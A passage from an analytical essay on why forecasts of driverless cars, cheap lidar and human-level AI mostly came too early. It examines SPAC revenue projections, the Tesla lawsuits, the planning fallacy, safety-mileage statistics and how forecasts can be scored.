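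McKinsey's cost forecast is more modest. All About Industries reports its estimate that a robotaxi ride could fall from about $8 a mile to $1.32 by 2035, or about 17% a year over ten years, provided that sensors, operations and maintenance get cheaper. Cheap lidar will help, but the forecast depends heavily on that condition, and if costs fall less than predicted, McKinsey could always say the condition wasn't met.

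*Here at Last*, an article from the consultancy BCG (Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues, 2026), describes a decade of early enthusiasm followed by disillusionment, with momentum returning by January 2026. McKinsey's survey respondents, however, had just pushed most of their forecast dates back again. Both accounts are reasonable, since self-driving taxis were growing quickly in selected cities while self-driving private cars and trucks were not.

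### Forecasts with probabilities

A user in the Hacker News thread suggested that anyone who wants a credible scorecard should put it on a third-party platform such as Metaculus. These platforms collect probabilities from many people and settle each question by a rule written in advance. This would have prevented most of the argument about Brooks's 2032 forecast, because the rule would have had to specify in 2018 whether remote helpers were allowed, and someone other than Brooks would have judged the result.

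In February 2018, six weeks after Brooks published his list, Scott Alexander published *Five More Years*, which gave only probabilities for its forecasts about the next five years. Alexander was a psychiatrist and blogger with no special knowledge of cars.

| Forecast for February 2023 | Probability | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average person can hail a self-driving car in at least one US city | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
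| The same in at least five of the ten largest US cities | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| An average person can buy a self-driving car for under $100,000 | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Self-driving trucks have replaced at least 5% of US truck drivers | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The average is 0.06, far better than the 0.59 the executives on the 2017 list got on the lenient reading. On Brooks's strict definition, the first answer becomes a no and the average rises to 0.21, which is still better than answering 50% every time. Four related questions are very little evidence of skill. But Alexander distinguished between a service in one city, a service in many and a car for sale, and gave them different probabilities, while many of the executives used one phrase, such as "self-driving cars on the road", for all of them.

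### Who was wrong, and in which direction

| Type of forecaster | Forecasts scored | Size of error | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar companies, on price | 8, from 6 companies | Median slip ratio at least 2.6 | Too early |
| Musk, on Tesla's cars | 10, from one person | Median at least about 4 | Too early |
| Executives and others on the 2017 list | 18, mostly carmakers | Median at least about 2, strict reading | Too early |
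| US robotics roadmaps | 5 goals, from 2 editions | Four met on time; one at least 2.7 | Mixed |
| Michigan panel | 5, from one group of 20 | Median at least 1.5, strict reading | Too early for private cars, too late for taxis |
| McKinsey's industry respondents | 1 | At least 1.2 | Too early |
| AI researchers, on laundry | 1 | At least 1.5 | Too early |
| Brooks, on driverless cars | 9, from one person on one day | Eight right; the other at most 0.46, plain reading | Too late |
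| Alexander | 4, from one person on one day | Brier score 0.06 | No clear direction |

Two rows contain only one forecast each, and three others each come from one person. The table supports the claim that people with less commercial interest made smaller errors, but only weakly, because they also answered different questions. Brooks mostly predicted what would not happen, which is safer when nearly everything is late. The Michigan panel mostly made longer-range forecasts than Musk did, and a given delay produces a lower slip ratio when the forecast is longer.

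Comparing forecasts made at about the same time removes part of this problem. In 2014 the panel's date for a car that could handle both city and freeway driving was 2025. Two of the three executives on the list that year were about as cautious, with Daimler's Zetsche saying 2025 and Jaguar Land Rover's Epple saying 2024. Audi's Moser said 2017, which was far too early. Most of the carmakers' forecasts that gave dates of 2019 to 2021 were made in 2015 and 2016, and there is no comparable panel from those years to show whether the engineers had also become too optimistic.

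## What the forecasters stood to gain

A company can profit from a forecast long before anyone knows whether it was right. Most of the people who gave early dates for cheap lidar or driverless cars worked for companies that needed money, customers or staff. Self-interest is a good explanation for the errors in the lidar companies' revenue forecasts, but it explains some of the other errors poorly.

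### How a forecast can pay

The most direct benefit is capital. Luminar raised nearly $600 million when it went public in December 2020 (Collision Repair, *Luminar raises nearly $600M gross proceeds*). Its revenue that year was about $14 million, so investors were paying almost entirely for the sales it expected to make later. From 2020 to 2024, Luminar took in about $230 million from customers, well under half of what the listing raised.

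A forecast can also raise the value of shares the forecaster already owns. *Luminar Stock Makes Smashing Nasdaq Debut*, in Optics & Photonics News, reported that Luminar's shares closed their first day at $22.98, about 26% above the previous day's price, making its 25-year-old founder, Austin Russell, a billionaire. His wealth was on paper, and the price also reflected great excitement among investors.

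Tesla sold customers software that it had not finished. In early 2017 Thomas LoSavio paid $3,000 for the Full Self-Driving package on a new Model S, according to the Northern District of California's *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025). LoSavio says he assumed the software would arrive in a year or two. At 5% interest, $3,000 from early 2017 would have grown to about $4,800 by December 2026, and Tesla has had the use of the money throughout. But keeping such a promise can be expensive. When Musk admitted in 2024 that buyers with older computers would need new ones, he added that he was "kind of glad that not that many people bought the FSD package".

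Forecasts also attract staff. Musk wrote before Tesla's AI Day in August 2021 that the event's sole goal was to persuade AI talent to join Tesla. At the event, he forecast a humanoid prototype for the following year.

Google's Sergey Brin made his 2012 forecast at the signing of a California law that Google had supported. The law required the state to write rules for self-driving cars, which gave Google a legal way to get its cars on the road. Brin spoke after the legislature had voted, so his forecast can't have helped pass the law, but officials would have more reason to write the rules quickly if they expected the cars within five years.

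Forecasts that discouraged a rival are harder to find. The executives' dates seem to have spurred rivals on, and the people who gained from the race were mostly those with startups to sell. In August 2016 Travis Kalanick said that if a competitor got to driverless taxis first, Uber would no longer be "a thing", and that month Uber agreed to buy the self-driving lorry startup Otto for shares then worth about $680 million.

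Firms that advise an industry can profit from making forecasts about it. In 2017 Intel was buying Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance chips and software, for about $15 billion. That June Intel published a study it had commissioned from the research firm Strategy Analytics, which forecast that self-driving vehicles would create a "passenger economy" worth $7 trillion in 2050. Strategy Analytics earned a fee, and Intel got a figure that made the purchase price look small. Consultancies such as McKinsey have a subtler conflict of interest, because they advise the companies whose prospects they forecast. They benefit mainly when clients expect a large change and think they need help with it. Clients can keep believing this even if the consultancy moves the predicted date back every two years.

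### What the lidar companies told investors

The lidar companies that listed through SPACs between 2020 and 2022 provide the best test of the self-interest explanation. They made numerical forecasts to people deciding whether to invest in them, and later had to report the results.

A SPAC is a listed shell company that takes a private firm public by merging with it. Its founders, called sponsors, sell shares to investors at $10 each and then usually have about two years to find a firm. Investors who dislike the proposed merger can get their money back. The sponsors typically pay about $25,000 for a fifth of all the shares, and their stake becomes worthless if no merger happens.

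Suppose a SPAC sells 40 million shares for $400 million and its sponsor gets another 10 million shares. If investors keep all their shares and the price falls to $1 after the merger, they lose $360 million, while the sponsor's shares are still worth $10 million. Sponsors usually also spend several million dollars on warrants, which can lose their value. The sponsor can therefore gain from a poor merger, and an exciting revenue forecast helps persuade investors to leave their money in.

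Companies that go public through a traditional stock market listing mostly talk about current products and near-term milestones because detailed long-range forecasts invite lawsuits (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers*, 2026). SPAC mergers made it easier to show investors a plan for the next several years. The three largest revenue forecasts from the lidar companies were for 2025.

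| Company | Merger completed | Revenue projected for 2025 | Revenue reported for 2025 | Share of projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminar | December 2020 | $837 million | About $53 million in nine months, then bankruptcy | Probably under 10% |
| Ouster | March 2021 | $1.58 billion | Under $200 million, including the former Velodyne business | Under 13% |
| Aeva | March 2021 | $880 million | Under $20 million | Under 3% |

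Velodyne had been selling lidar for years, so its plan looked safer. SPACInsider's *Graf Industrial Corporation*, a profile of the SPAC that merged with it, records that Velodyne expected positive free cash flow and positive earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation in 2022. Instead, its revenue fell from $101 million in 2019 to about $62 million in 2021 and $44 million in 2022, and it made a large loss.

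AEye and Cepton also presented plans for rapid growth. AEye's revenue fell from about $3.6 million in 2022 to $0.2 million in 2024. Cepton's revenue was about $13 million in 2023, and Koito, a Japanese maker of car lamps, bought the company in January 2025.

The forecasts in the table could hardly all have come true. Together the three companies expected about $3.3 billion in 2025. Carmakers fitted 3.8 million lidars worldwide that year, by Sigmaintell's count, worth a little under $1 billion at Hesai's average price of about $250. Sales to robot makers, factories and lorry companies add to that, but the three firms also had to share the market with Hesai, RoboSense and Huawei. Each company was in effect forecasting a much larger market and a large share of it for itself. An investor could have noticed the conflict between those shares in 2021 by adding up the forecasts in the companies'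 presentations.

Some of the terms were also misleading. Luminar's reported "order book" was an estimate of sales over the lifetime of car programmes, according to the definition reprinted in Collision Repair, though most people would take the term to mean orders. The estimate depended on further development work and on purchase contracts that carmakers had not yet signed.

The best-known lidar companies soon went bankrupt or merged. Quanergy, whose chief executive had promised $100 lidar by 2018, listed through a SPAC in February 2022 and filed for bankruptcy that December. Velodyne merged with Ouster in February 2023. Luminar filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, and MicroVision then bought its lidar business for about $33 million, around a twentieth of what Luminar raised when it listed.

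Overoptimistic projections were common among firms that listed through SPAC mergers, not just lidar companies. *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*, a study of mergers from 2004 to 2021, found that 80% of the firms published projections, on average for four years ahead. Of those whose later revenue the researchers could observe, only 35% met or beat the projection, and the share was lower for longer horizons. Projected growth was about three times what comparable firms achieved.

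Sponsors who had run only one SPAC missed by more than those who had run several. Repeat sponsors may have exaggerated less because they planned to return to the same investors, or they may have been better at choosing companies.

The forecasts also seem to have attracted small investors, the people least able to check them. In *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?*, Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar examined the five days around each merger announcement. The faster the projected growth, the more the share price rose relative to what the market would predict, and the more small investors traded. They found little sign that institutional investors responded. Companies with faster projected growth were also more likely to face class actions later. These are associations, and a fast-growing product could excite small investors with or without a forecast. University at Buffalo (2022) quotes Michael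 Dambra's harsher conclusion that SPAC companies "provide misleading projections to elicit investments, especially from retail investors".

### When a wrong forecast is legal

US law protects companies that make honest forecasts. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors can't win a lawsuit over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. They also can't win without proving that the speaker knew it was false. Without this "safe harbor", a company that shared its plans would risk a lawsuit whenever they failed, and many companies would say nothing.

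*Friedman v. Tesla* (2021) shows how far the protection goes. Investors sued over Tesla's 2017 goal of building 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of that year. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* notes that factory staff had suggested to Musk that the goal was unreasonable. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, still upheld the dismissal of the suit because internal disagreement does not by itself show an intent to deceive.

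Congress had excluded traditional IPOs and "blank check" companies from the safe harbor, but the legal definition of a blank check company covered only companies selling very cheap "penny stock". SPACs sold their shares at $10, so their lawyers could argue that the safe harbor covered merger forecasts.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, closed this gap in 2024. Its new rules count SPACs as blank check companies whatever their share price, according to Cooley PubCo (2024). The rules also make the private firm in a registered merger liable for false statements in the registration documents. Investors suing under that part of the law don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Firms can still publish projections but have to disclose more about them. The SEC's guidance on presenting projections covers all companies' filings, according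 to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts Final Rules to Align SPACs More Closely with IPOs* (2024). The rules took effect on 1 July 2024, more than two years after the last of these lidar companies listed.

### Tesla in court

Courts and regulators have treated Tesla's forecasts much more leniently than its claims about its existing cars. Shareholders sued Tesla and Musk, arguing that from 2019 to 2023 they misled investors about the safety, abilities and timing of Tesla's self-driving technology. A federal judge dismissed the suit in September 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reported that, for most of the statements, the safe harbor for forward-looking statements protected them, they were too general to sue over, or they were not false when Musk or Tesla made them.

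The shareholders lost again in December 2025, when the Ninth Circuit held in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025) that at least four of Musk's eight statements about timing were clearly opinions. Under a 2015 Supreme Court decision, an opinion isn't a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. Investors have to show that the speaker did not honestly hold it, that it contained a false fact, or that it was misleading because it left out something about its basis. The shareholders had not shown that Musk disbelieved his own dates. The court also found that they had not shown the remaining statements were false, even if those weren't strictly opinions. Letters that Tesla later sent to a California regulator couldn't prove that Musk's statements were false when he made them.

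Musk made a profit of nearly $34 billion from selling Tesla shares during the period, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The appeals court gave this little weight because he sold after the disclosures that supposedly revealed the truth, and he needed cash to buy Twitter. The judges refused to rehear the case in January 2026 (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026).

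Tesla customers at first had more success suing over a claim about the present than over a forecast. LoSavio's lawsuit concerns both Tesla's 2016 statement that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving and Musk's forecast that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country. In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin let thousands of California buyers sue together over the hardware statement, which was on Tesla's website from October 2016 to August 2024. She reasoned that nearly everyone who paid thousands of dollars for the package would have read about it on the website, because Tesla sells directly to customers and does little conventional advertising.

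Lin refused to do the same for the cross-country forecast. Musk had made it only four times, it wasn't on the website, and his 2017 post about it drew around 300 responses. Writers have repeated the forecast so often since it failed that readers may easily overestimate how many buyers knew of it when they bought their cars.

On 16 October 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the class action order for the hardware statement too. The judges held that the plaintiffs couldn't show every buyer had seen it, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether the statement was false, and the lawsuit is still pending. The plaintiffs have since asked the full court to intervene, as Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports. If they fail, few buyers are likely to sue alone over a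 few thousand dollars, so Tesla might never have to refund most of them even if the statement was false.

In these three cases, only California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, has so far ruled against Tesla. In December 2025 it decided that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, because the cars could not drive themselves when Tesla advertised them and still could not, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). A judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars, but the DMV instead gave the company 60 days to stop using the name "Autopilot".

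Tesla kept its licences because it complied, as the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name of the other product. Later in February, it asked a Los Angeles court to cancel the decision, calling the order "deeply flawed", according to *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026).

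These outcomes are weak evidence of how good Musk's forecasts were. A court can find no fraud without deciding whether a forecast was reasonable, and it is legal to make sincere forecasts that are wrong every year.

### Does self-interest explain the errors?

People with nothing to sell made some of the same mistakes. Anthony Foxx, then US Transport Secretary, forecast that driverless cars would be in use all over the world by 2025. He joined the ride-hailing company Lyft three years later, but there is no sign that he had this in mind when he made the forecast. A Guardian headline in September 2015 read "from 2020 you will become a permanent backseat driver". The AI researchers who expected laundry-folding robots by about 2022 were also too early.

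Officials and journalists got much of their information from the companies, though. If a minister repeats a date that carmakers supplied, the date may still reflect the carmakers' interests. The researchers' laundry forecast is better evidence because they had little reason to copy a company's date.

The Michigan panel's error was about half the carmakers', judging by the lower bounds on their slip ratios. This gives a very rough idea of how much error might remain when a forecast isn't also a sales pitch, though most of the panellists worked in the car industry.

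Many insiders also put money behind their forecasts. GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion on Argo AI. Given these sums, the carmakers' announcements were probably not just publicity. But the money came from shareholders, and an executive can benefit from a rising share price for years before a project fails.

Personal stakes are more informative. When Velodyne announced its merger, its founder David Hall and corporate investors including Ford were to keep more than 80% of the combined company, according to Velodyne (2020). This is only limited evidence of confidence, because some holders could sell shares for cash as part of the deal, and Ford had sold its whole stake by the end of the year. Russell's behaviour is stronger evidence of sincerity. In October 2025, months after resigning as Luminar's chief executive and with the company close to collapse,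 he offered to buy it.

Self-interest also fails to explain why Musk's production targets were so much more accurate than his self-driving dates.

Critics have interests too. Waymo's executives benefit if regulators and passengers believe that cameras alone aren't safe enough. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete for customers with the humanoids he criticises, and as a public sceptic he has a reputation to protect. These interests don't make the critics' arguments wrong, but a reader who discounts Musk's forecasts for bias should also discount Waymo's opinion of Tesla somewhat.

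### Lying, self-deception and selection

Forecasters with a financial stake can be too optimistic for several reasons. An executive may exaggerate deliberately, or may come to believe a forecast because it is profitable to believe it. Or money may not bias anyone, and optimists may simply be more likely to start companies.

Stock analysts are a useful comparison because they make thousands of forecasts, and some have a clear conflict of interest, such as working for a bank that earns fees from the company they are assessing. In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2014), Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar distinguished deliberate exaggeration from honest optimism by comparing analysts' recommendations, such as "buy", with their earnings forecasts. Small investors tend to follow the recommendations, while professionals pay more attention to the earnings forecasts. An analyst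 who truly overrates a company should be too positive in both, whereas one who is exaggerating for small investors will pair a strong recommendation with a more sober earnings forecast. The lower forecast also pleases the company's managers, because they can beat it. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that many analysts with conflicts of interest combined strong recommendations with sober forecasts in this way.

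The same test applies to Tesla, which described its progress to both the public and a regulator. In late 2020 and early 2021, its staff wrote to the California DMV about a feature for driving on city streets. The letters were equivocal about whether Tesla could reach full autonomy by the end of the year, while Musk, the chief executive, was publicly confident. That is some evidence that Tesla tailored its forecasts to its audience. But the staff also explained that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", which is a poor method but an honest one. The difference may only show that the staff were more careful than Musk.

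People often deceive themselves even when they are paid to be accurate. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) describes experiments in which pairs of people read the same documents from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One played the injured rider and the other the defendant, and both guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess. The riders' guesses averaged about $14,500 higher than the defendants'. The gap was much smaller when people learned their role only after reading the documents, which suggests that having a side changed how they read the evidence. Founders likewise already have a side when they read their test results.

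Selection can produce large errors even when forecasters are honest and their reasoning is unbiased. Suppose that driverless cars are really 10 years away, and many engineers estimate the time independently. Their estimates follow a bell curve with an average of exactly 10 years and a standard deviation of 3. Only those who expect the cars within 5 years think it worth starting a company. They are about 5% of the engineers, and their average estimate is 3.8 years. The slip ratio for that average is 10 ÷ 3.8, or about 2.6, close to the median for the lidar price forecasts. The match is a coincidence, since the numbers are invented, but the example shows that selection alone could produce errors of that size.

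Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien, in *Self-Selection and Analyst Coverage* (1997), found that analysts tend to start covering companies they feel positive about and drop the others, so published forecasts are more optimistic than analysts' opinions overall. In the lidar industry, investors also favor optimistic forecasts. A startup that honestly projected $70 million for 2025 would have struggled to raise money alongside one projecting $837 million.

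Selection can explain founders' early forecasts, but it much less easily explains why a founder would set a new short deadline each time the last one fails. That takes self-deception, exaggeration or an unusual inability to learn from past forecasts. The SPAC forecasts are probably the strongest case for some deliberate exaggeration, since the money came immediately, small investors responded to high growth figures, and the companies had legal reasons to think they were protected. But Luminar later spent heavily on factories and staff, as a company would if it believed its projections.

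Public statements don't show which explanation fits any one person, because a liar, a self-deceiver and a sincere optimist would all have given the same early date. Internal documents could show this. If a lidar company based its hiring and factory orders in 2020 on a much lower sales forecast than the one in its merger presentation, it was exaggerating. If the two forecasts matched, its managers were probably sincere, even though investors lost their money.

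## Why most of the errors ran early

The AI researchers who expected robots to fold laundry by about 2022 had no robots to sell, and their date was still too early. Errors like that can be explained by ordinary mistakes in reasoning, not by motives, and most of those mistakes make a date too early.

### The planning fallacy

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team that was writing a school textbook on judgment. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how much longer the draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls that he then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The book took eight years, a slip ratio of about 4. The expert had already known about those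 other teams, but had given an estimate in the same range as everyone else's.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, call this the planning fallacy and distinguish two ways of predicting. Under the inside view, a forecaster studies the project itself and adds up its parts. Under the outside view, the forecaster asks how long similar past projects, called a reference class, usually took. The inside view tends to give early dates because a plan includes the steps people expect but leaves out strikes, illnesses and late deliveries. Each of these is unlikely, but at least one of them is quite likely to happen. Safety margins are rarely large enough, because people start from the original date and don't move far from it.

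Wishful thinking plays a part, but Kahneman and Tversky note that the planning fallacy often occurs even when forecasters are penalized for underestimating. They also argue that close involvement in a project makes the fallacy worse, because people come to see the project as unique. If so, the engineers who knew the most about a driverless car were especially prone to it. New kinds of product have no obvious class of past projects to compare them with, so Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing percentage overruns, which depend on how realistic planners are and vary less between fields. The slip ratio is the equivalent measure for time.

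In the best-known test, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students with a thesis nearly finished when they would hand it in.

| What the students had to predict | Average prediction | Share who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate guess | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
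| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, so their best guesses had a slip ratio of about 1.6. That ratio understates the delay, because the average leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Students who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation was 0.77), so forecasts that run early can still show which project will finish first. The Michigan panel, however, got the order wrong by putting self-driving private cars ahead of robotaxis.

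In further experiments, Buehler and colleagues had people think aloud while predicting. The participants mostly described how the work would go and paid little attention to how earlier work had gone. They blamed past lateness on outside, temporary causes, which gave them no reason to doubt the next date. Tesla most recently gave the same type of explanation for the shortfall of its HW3 computer, blaming a faulty component. That may well be true, but it also makes the failure of the old forecast look like bad luck. In the experiments, the bias toward early dates disappeared when the researchers told people to connect their past experience with the new prediction.

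The thesis students' results show that people with nothing to sell also finish later than they predict. But the students were weeks from the end of a familiar kind of task, so their results don't show that the planning fallacy alone could produce the ratios of 2 to 4 found for carmakers and Musk.

### From a demonstration to a service

A car that fails once every 1,000 miles will complete a 20-mile demonstration 98 times out of 100. A car that fails once every million miles will complete it practically every time. A journalist in the back seat can't tell the two apart, but only the better car is anywhere near ready to carry the public with nobody at the wheel. (Human drivers have a reported crash about every 530,000 miles.)

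Getting from one failure per 1,000 miles to one per million means cutting the failure rate by a factor of 1,000, or about ten halvings (2¹⁰ is 1,024). A team that halves the rate once a year needs ten years, and a team that does it twice a year needs five. The date depends entirely on the pace of improvement, which forecasters can't infer from the demonstration. A forecaster who assumes two halvings a year when the team achieves one will have a slip ratio of 2.

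Progress is also misleading midway through the process. After five halvings, failures have fallen from 1,000 per million miles to about 31, a 97% reduction, but half the work remains. An engineer who reports at that point that the problem is nearly solved badly underestimates the time left.

Steady halving may even be too optimistic. Under Dolgov's rule, each tenfold improvement takes ten times as much work as the last. If a team of constant size made the first tenfold improvement in one month, the second would take ten months and the third a hundred. All three would take more than nine years, whereas someone extrapolating from the first month would have predicted three months.

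### Proving that a car is safe

A car that drives well enough still has to be shown to do so, and deaths on the road are so rare that this takes a lot of driving. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how much in 2016 for the research organisation RAND. If *R* is the chance of driving one mile without a fatal failure, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times. To have confidence *C* that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, one needs enough miles that a fleet with the human death rate would get that far without a death with a probability of only 1 − *C*. Solving for *n* gives

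*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*)

Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. (The more recent rate of 1.25 deaths gives the 240 million miles mentioned earlier.) A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million autonomous miles from 2009 to 2015, nearly all with an employee ready to take over.

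Stronger claims need far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that its death rate is 20% below the human rate, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection applies to the figures in billions, but not to the 275 million, which comes from the exact formula above.

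Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, including miles with no passenger. It was driving over 4 million miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million in early July. Tesla's 10 million miles are a small fraction of that.

Driving 275 million miles is enough only if there are no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries in its results, and acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

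Injuries are much easier to study than deaths because they are more common, and a big difference shows up sooner than a small one. Kalra and Paddock calculated that detecting a 20% improvement in the injury rate takes 161 million miles. By their formula, detecting an 85% improvement takes only about a hundredth of that distance. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, found an improvement of about that size over human drivers after 7.14 million miles. Some of them are Waymo's own safety researchers, but the crash reports they used are public.

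The difficulty of getting cars to drive reliably caused most of the delay to the first driverless services, and the need for proof of safety explains less of it. Waymo opened its service to the public in October 2020 and reported its first million driverless miles only in early 2023, so it didn't wait for a statistical result on deaths. Kalra and Paddock had argued that no test fleet was large enough to produce one, so the miles had to come from the service itself. The shortage of evidence better explains why services expanded cautiously afterwards.

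### When several things have to go right

For driverless cars to become common by some date, the technology has to work, the cost has to be low enough, officials have to grant permits and people have to want the rides. Suppose each condition has an 80% chance of being met in time, independently of the others. The chance that all four are met is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%, even though a forecaster who looks at them one by one will find each encouraging. For the combined chance to be 80%, each condition would need a chance of about 95%.

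The four conditions are not really independent. A recession would hurt both funding and demand, and a bad crash would alarm both officials and passengers. The chance of success depends a lot on such connections, even though the probability of each condition stays at 80%.

| How the conditions are related | Chance that all four are ready |
|---|---|
| No two ever fail together | 20% |
| Independent | 41% |
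| Moderately linked: in good times each has 95%, in equally likely bad times 65% | 50% |
| All succeed or fail together | 80% |

So shared causes make a single project more likely to succeed, because the failures overlap instead of adding up. But meeting some conditions can make others harder to meet. Extra sensors, for example, can make a car ready sooner but more expensive, which moves the answer back towards the top of the table.

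A forecast can be too early even when the forecaster judges every part without bias. If it depends on four independent conditions, each with an even chance of being ready by 2020, the chance that all four will be ready by then is only 6%. A forecaster who predicts 2020 will usually be too early about the whole, even though they are too early about each part only half the time. Kahneman and Tversky made the same point about building projects, and cited evidence that people don't intuitively allow for it.

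A critic can misuse the calculation by listing conditions until anything looks impossible. Waymo's first service needed permission in only one state, few customers and no profit, so two or three of the four conditions hardly applied. They matter far more for forecasts of widespread use. The chance of at least one success also rises with the number of companies trying. If five independent companies each have a 41% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 93%. The true figure is lower because rivals share many of the same problems. Even so, this effect probably helps explain why the industry's average forecast date was good for the first driverless service anywhere but poor for nearly every individual company.

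### Copied dates and changing words

Nine of the scored forecasts on the 2017 list were made between January 2016 and January 2017, and all nine named a year from 2018 to 2021. One of them, from GM's Holman, was explicitly a report of what most of the industry expected.

Forecasters who copied one another would produce a cluster like that, but so would forecasters who independently judged the same demonstrations. Kahneman's textbook team wrote their estimates privately and were still within a year of one another. The Michigan panel is better evidence that forecasters influence one another, because its "never" answers nearly vanished after panellists saw the others' answers. To prevent such influence, Kahneman recommends collecting each person's estimate confidentially before any discussion.

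A cluster of forecasts contains less information than it seems to. If *n* forecasts are equally uncertain and the correlation between any two of their errors is *ρ*, averaging them is only as accurate as averaging *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging the forecasts of twenty executives is about as accurate as averaging 1.9 independent forecasts.

Copying spreads any error in the original dates, so it makes forecasts too early only if the dates in circulation are already too early, which they may well be. AI Impacts (2015), a project that studies AI forecasts, argues that early dates for human-level AI reach the public more often than late ones, partly because people are more eager to state beliefs they think others don't hold. In what it calls a rough comparison, it found that surveys gave dates up to two decades later than public statements by similar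 groups. An executive who takes a date from the newspapers is therefore probably copying an optimistic one.

Ambiguous wording can also make an accurate forecast look too early. An engineer who said in 2015 that self-driving cars were five years away, and meant taxis in one mapped suburb, was right almost to the month. A reader who thought the engineer meant a family car with no steering wheel would count the forecast as wrong. Some of the recorded error therefore comes from ambiguous wording, though six of the eighteen scored forecasts on the 2017 list are wrong under every interpretation.

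### Expert dates for human-level AI

People have forecast human-level AI for much longer than driverless cars, so we can look for patterns across decades. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 dated forecasts made since 1950. Of the 62 they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed were distributed in much the same way. They concluded that experts' dates were indistinguishable from anyone else's. They also rejected the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

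Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion about experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the column they had used to identify experts actually recorded how each person had arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible methods. AI researchers who gave an argument for their date could therefore count as non-experts, and Brooks and Moravec were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the forecasts by occupation.

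| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, so the data no longer support the claim that expertise makes no difference to the dates people forecast. These figures can't show whether expertise makes the forecasts more accurate. The earliest dates come from people who had chosen to work on general AI, as one would expect if optimists are more likely to enter a field. The finding that forecasters prefer dates about twenty years away still partly holds, though Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse".

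The 2012 paper's point about feedback has held up better. Armstrong and Sotala draw on research showing that experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and badly when they don't. Someone who forecasts human-level AI in twenty years may never find out. Carmakers forecast much nearer dates, but the results still came too late to improve their next forecasts. In January 2017, Audi's Keogh promised a self-driving car for 2020, before the company's earlier forecast for 2017 had come due.

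### The errors that ran late

The outside view tends to overestimate how long a task will take. In their last experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when someone else would finish a task. The observers made more use of the person's past record, and they overestimated the time. An outsider can know about past delays but often can't see how much of the work is done.

Brooks's verdict on Tesla in January 2026 resembles this. After ten years of missed dates, it was reasonable to expect another, but by Tesla's count the driverless service began three weeks later. McKinsey's respondents may have made a similar mistake in 2023, when they pushed their date for large-scale robotaxis back to 2030 after two years in which prominent projects closed.

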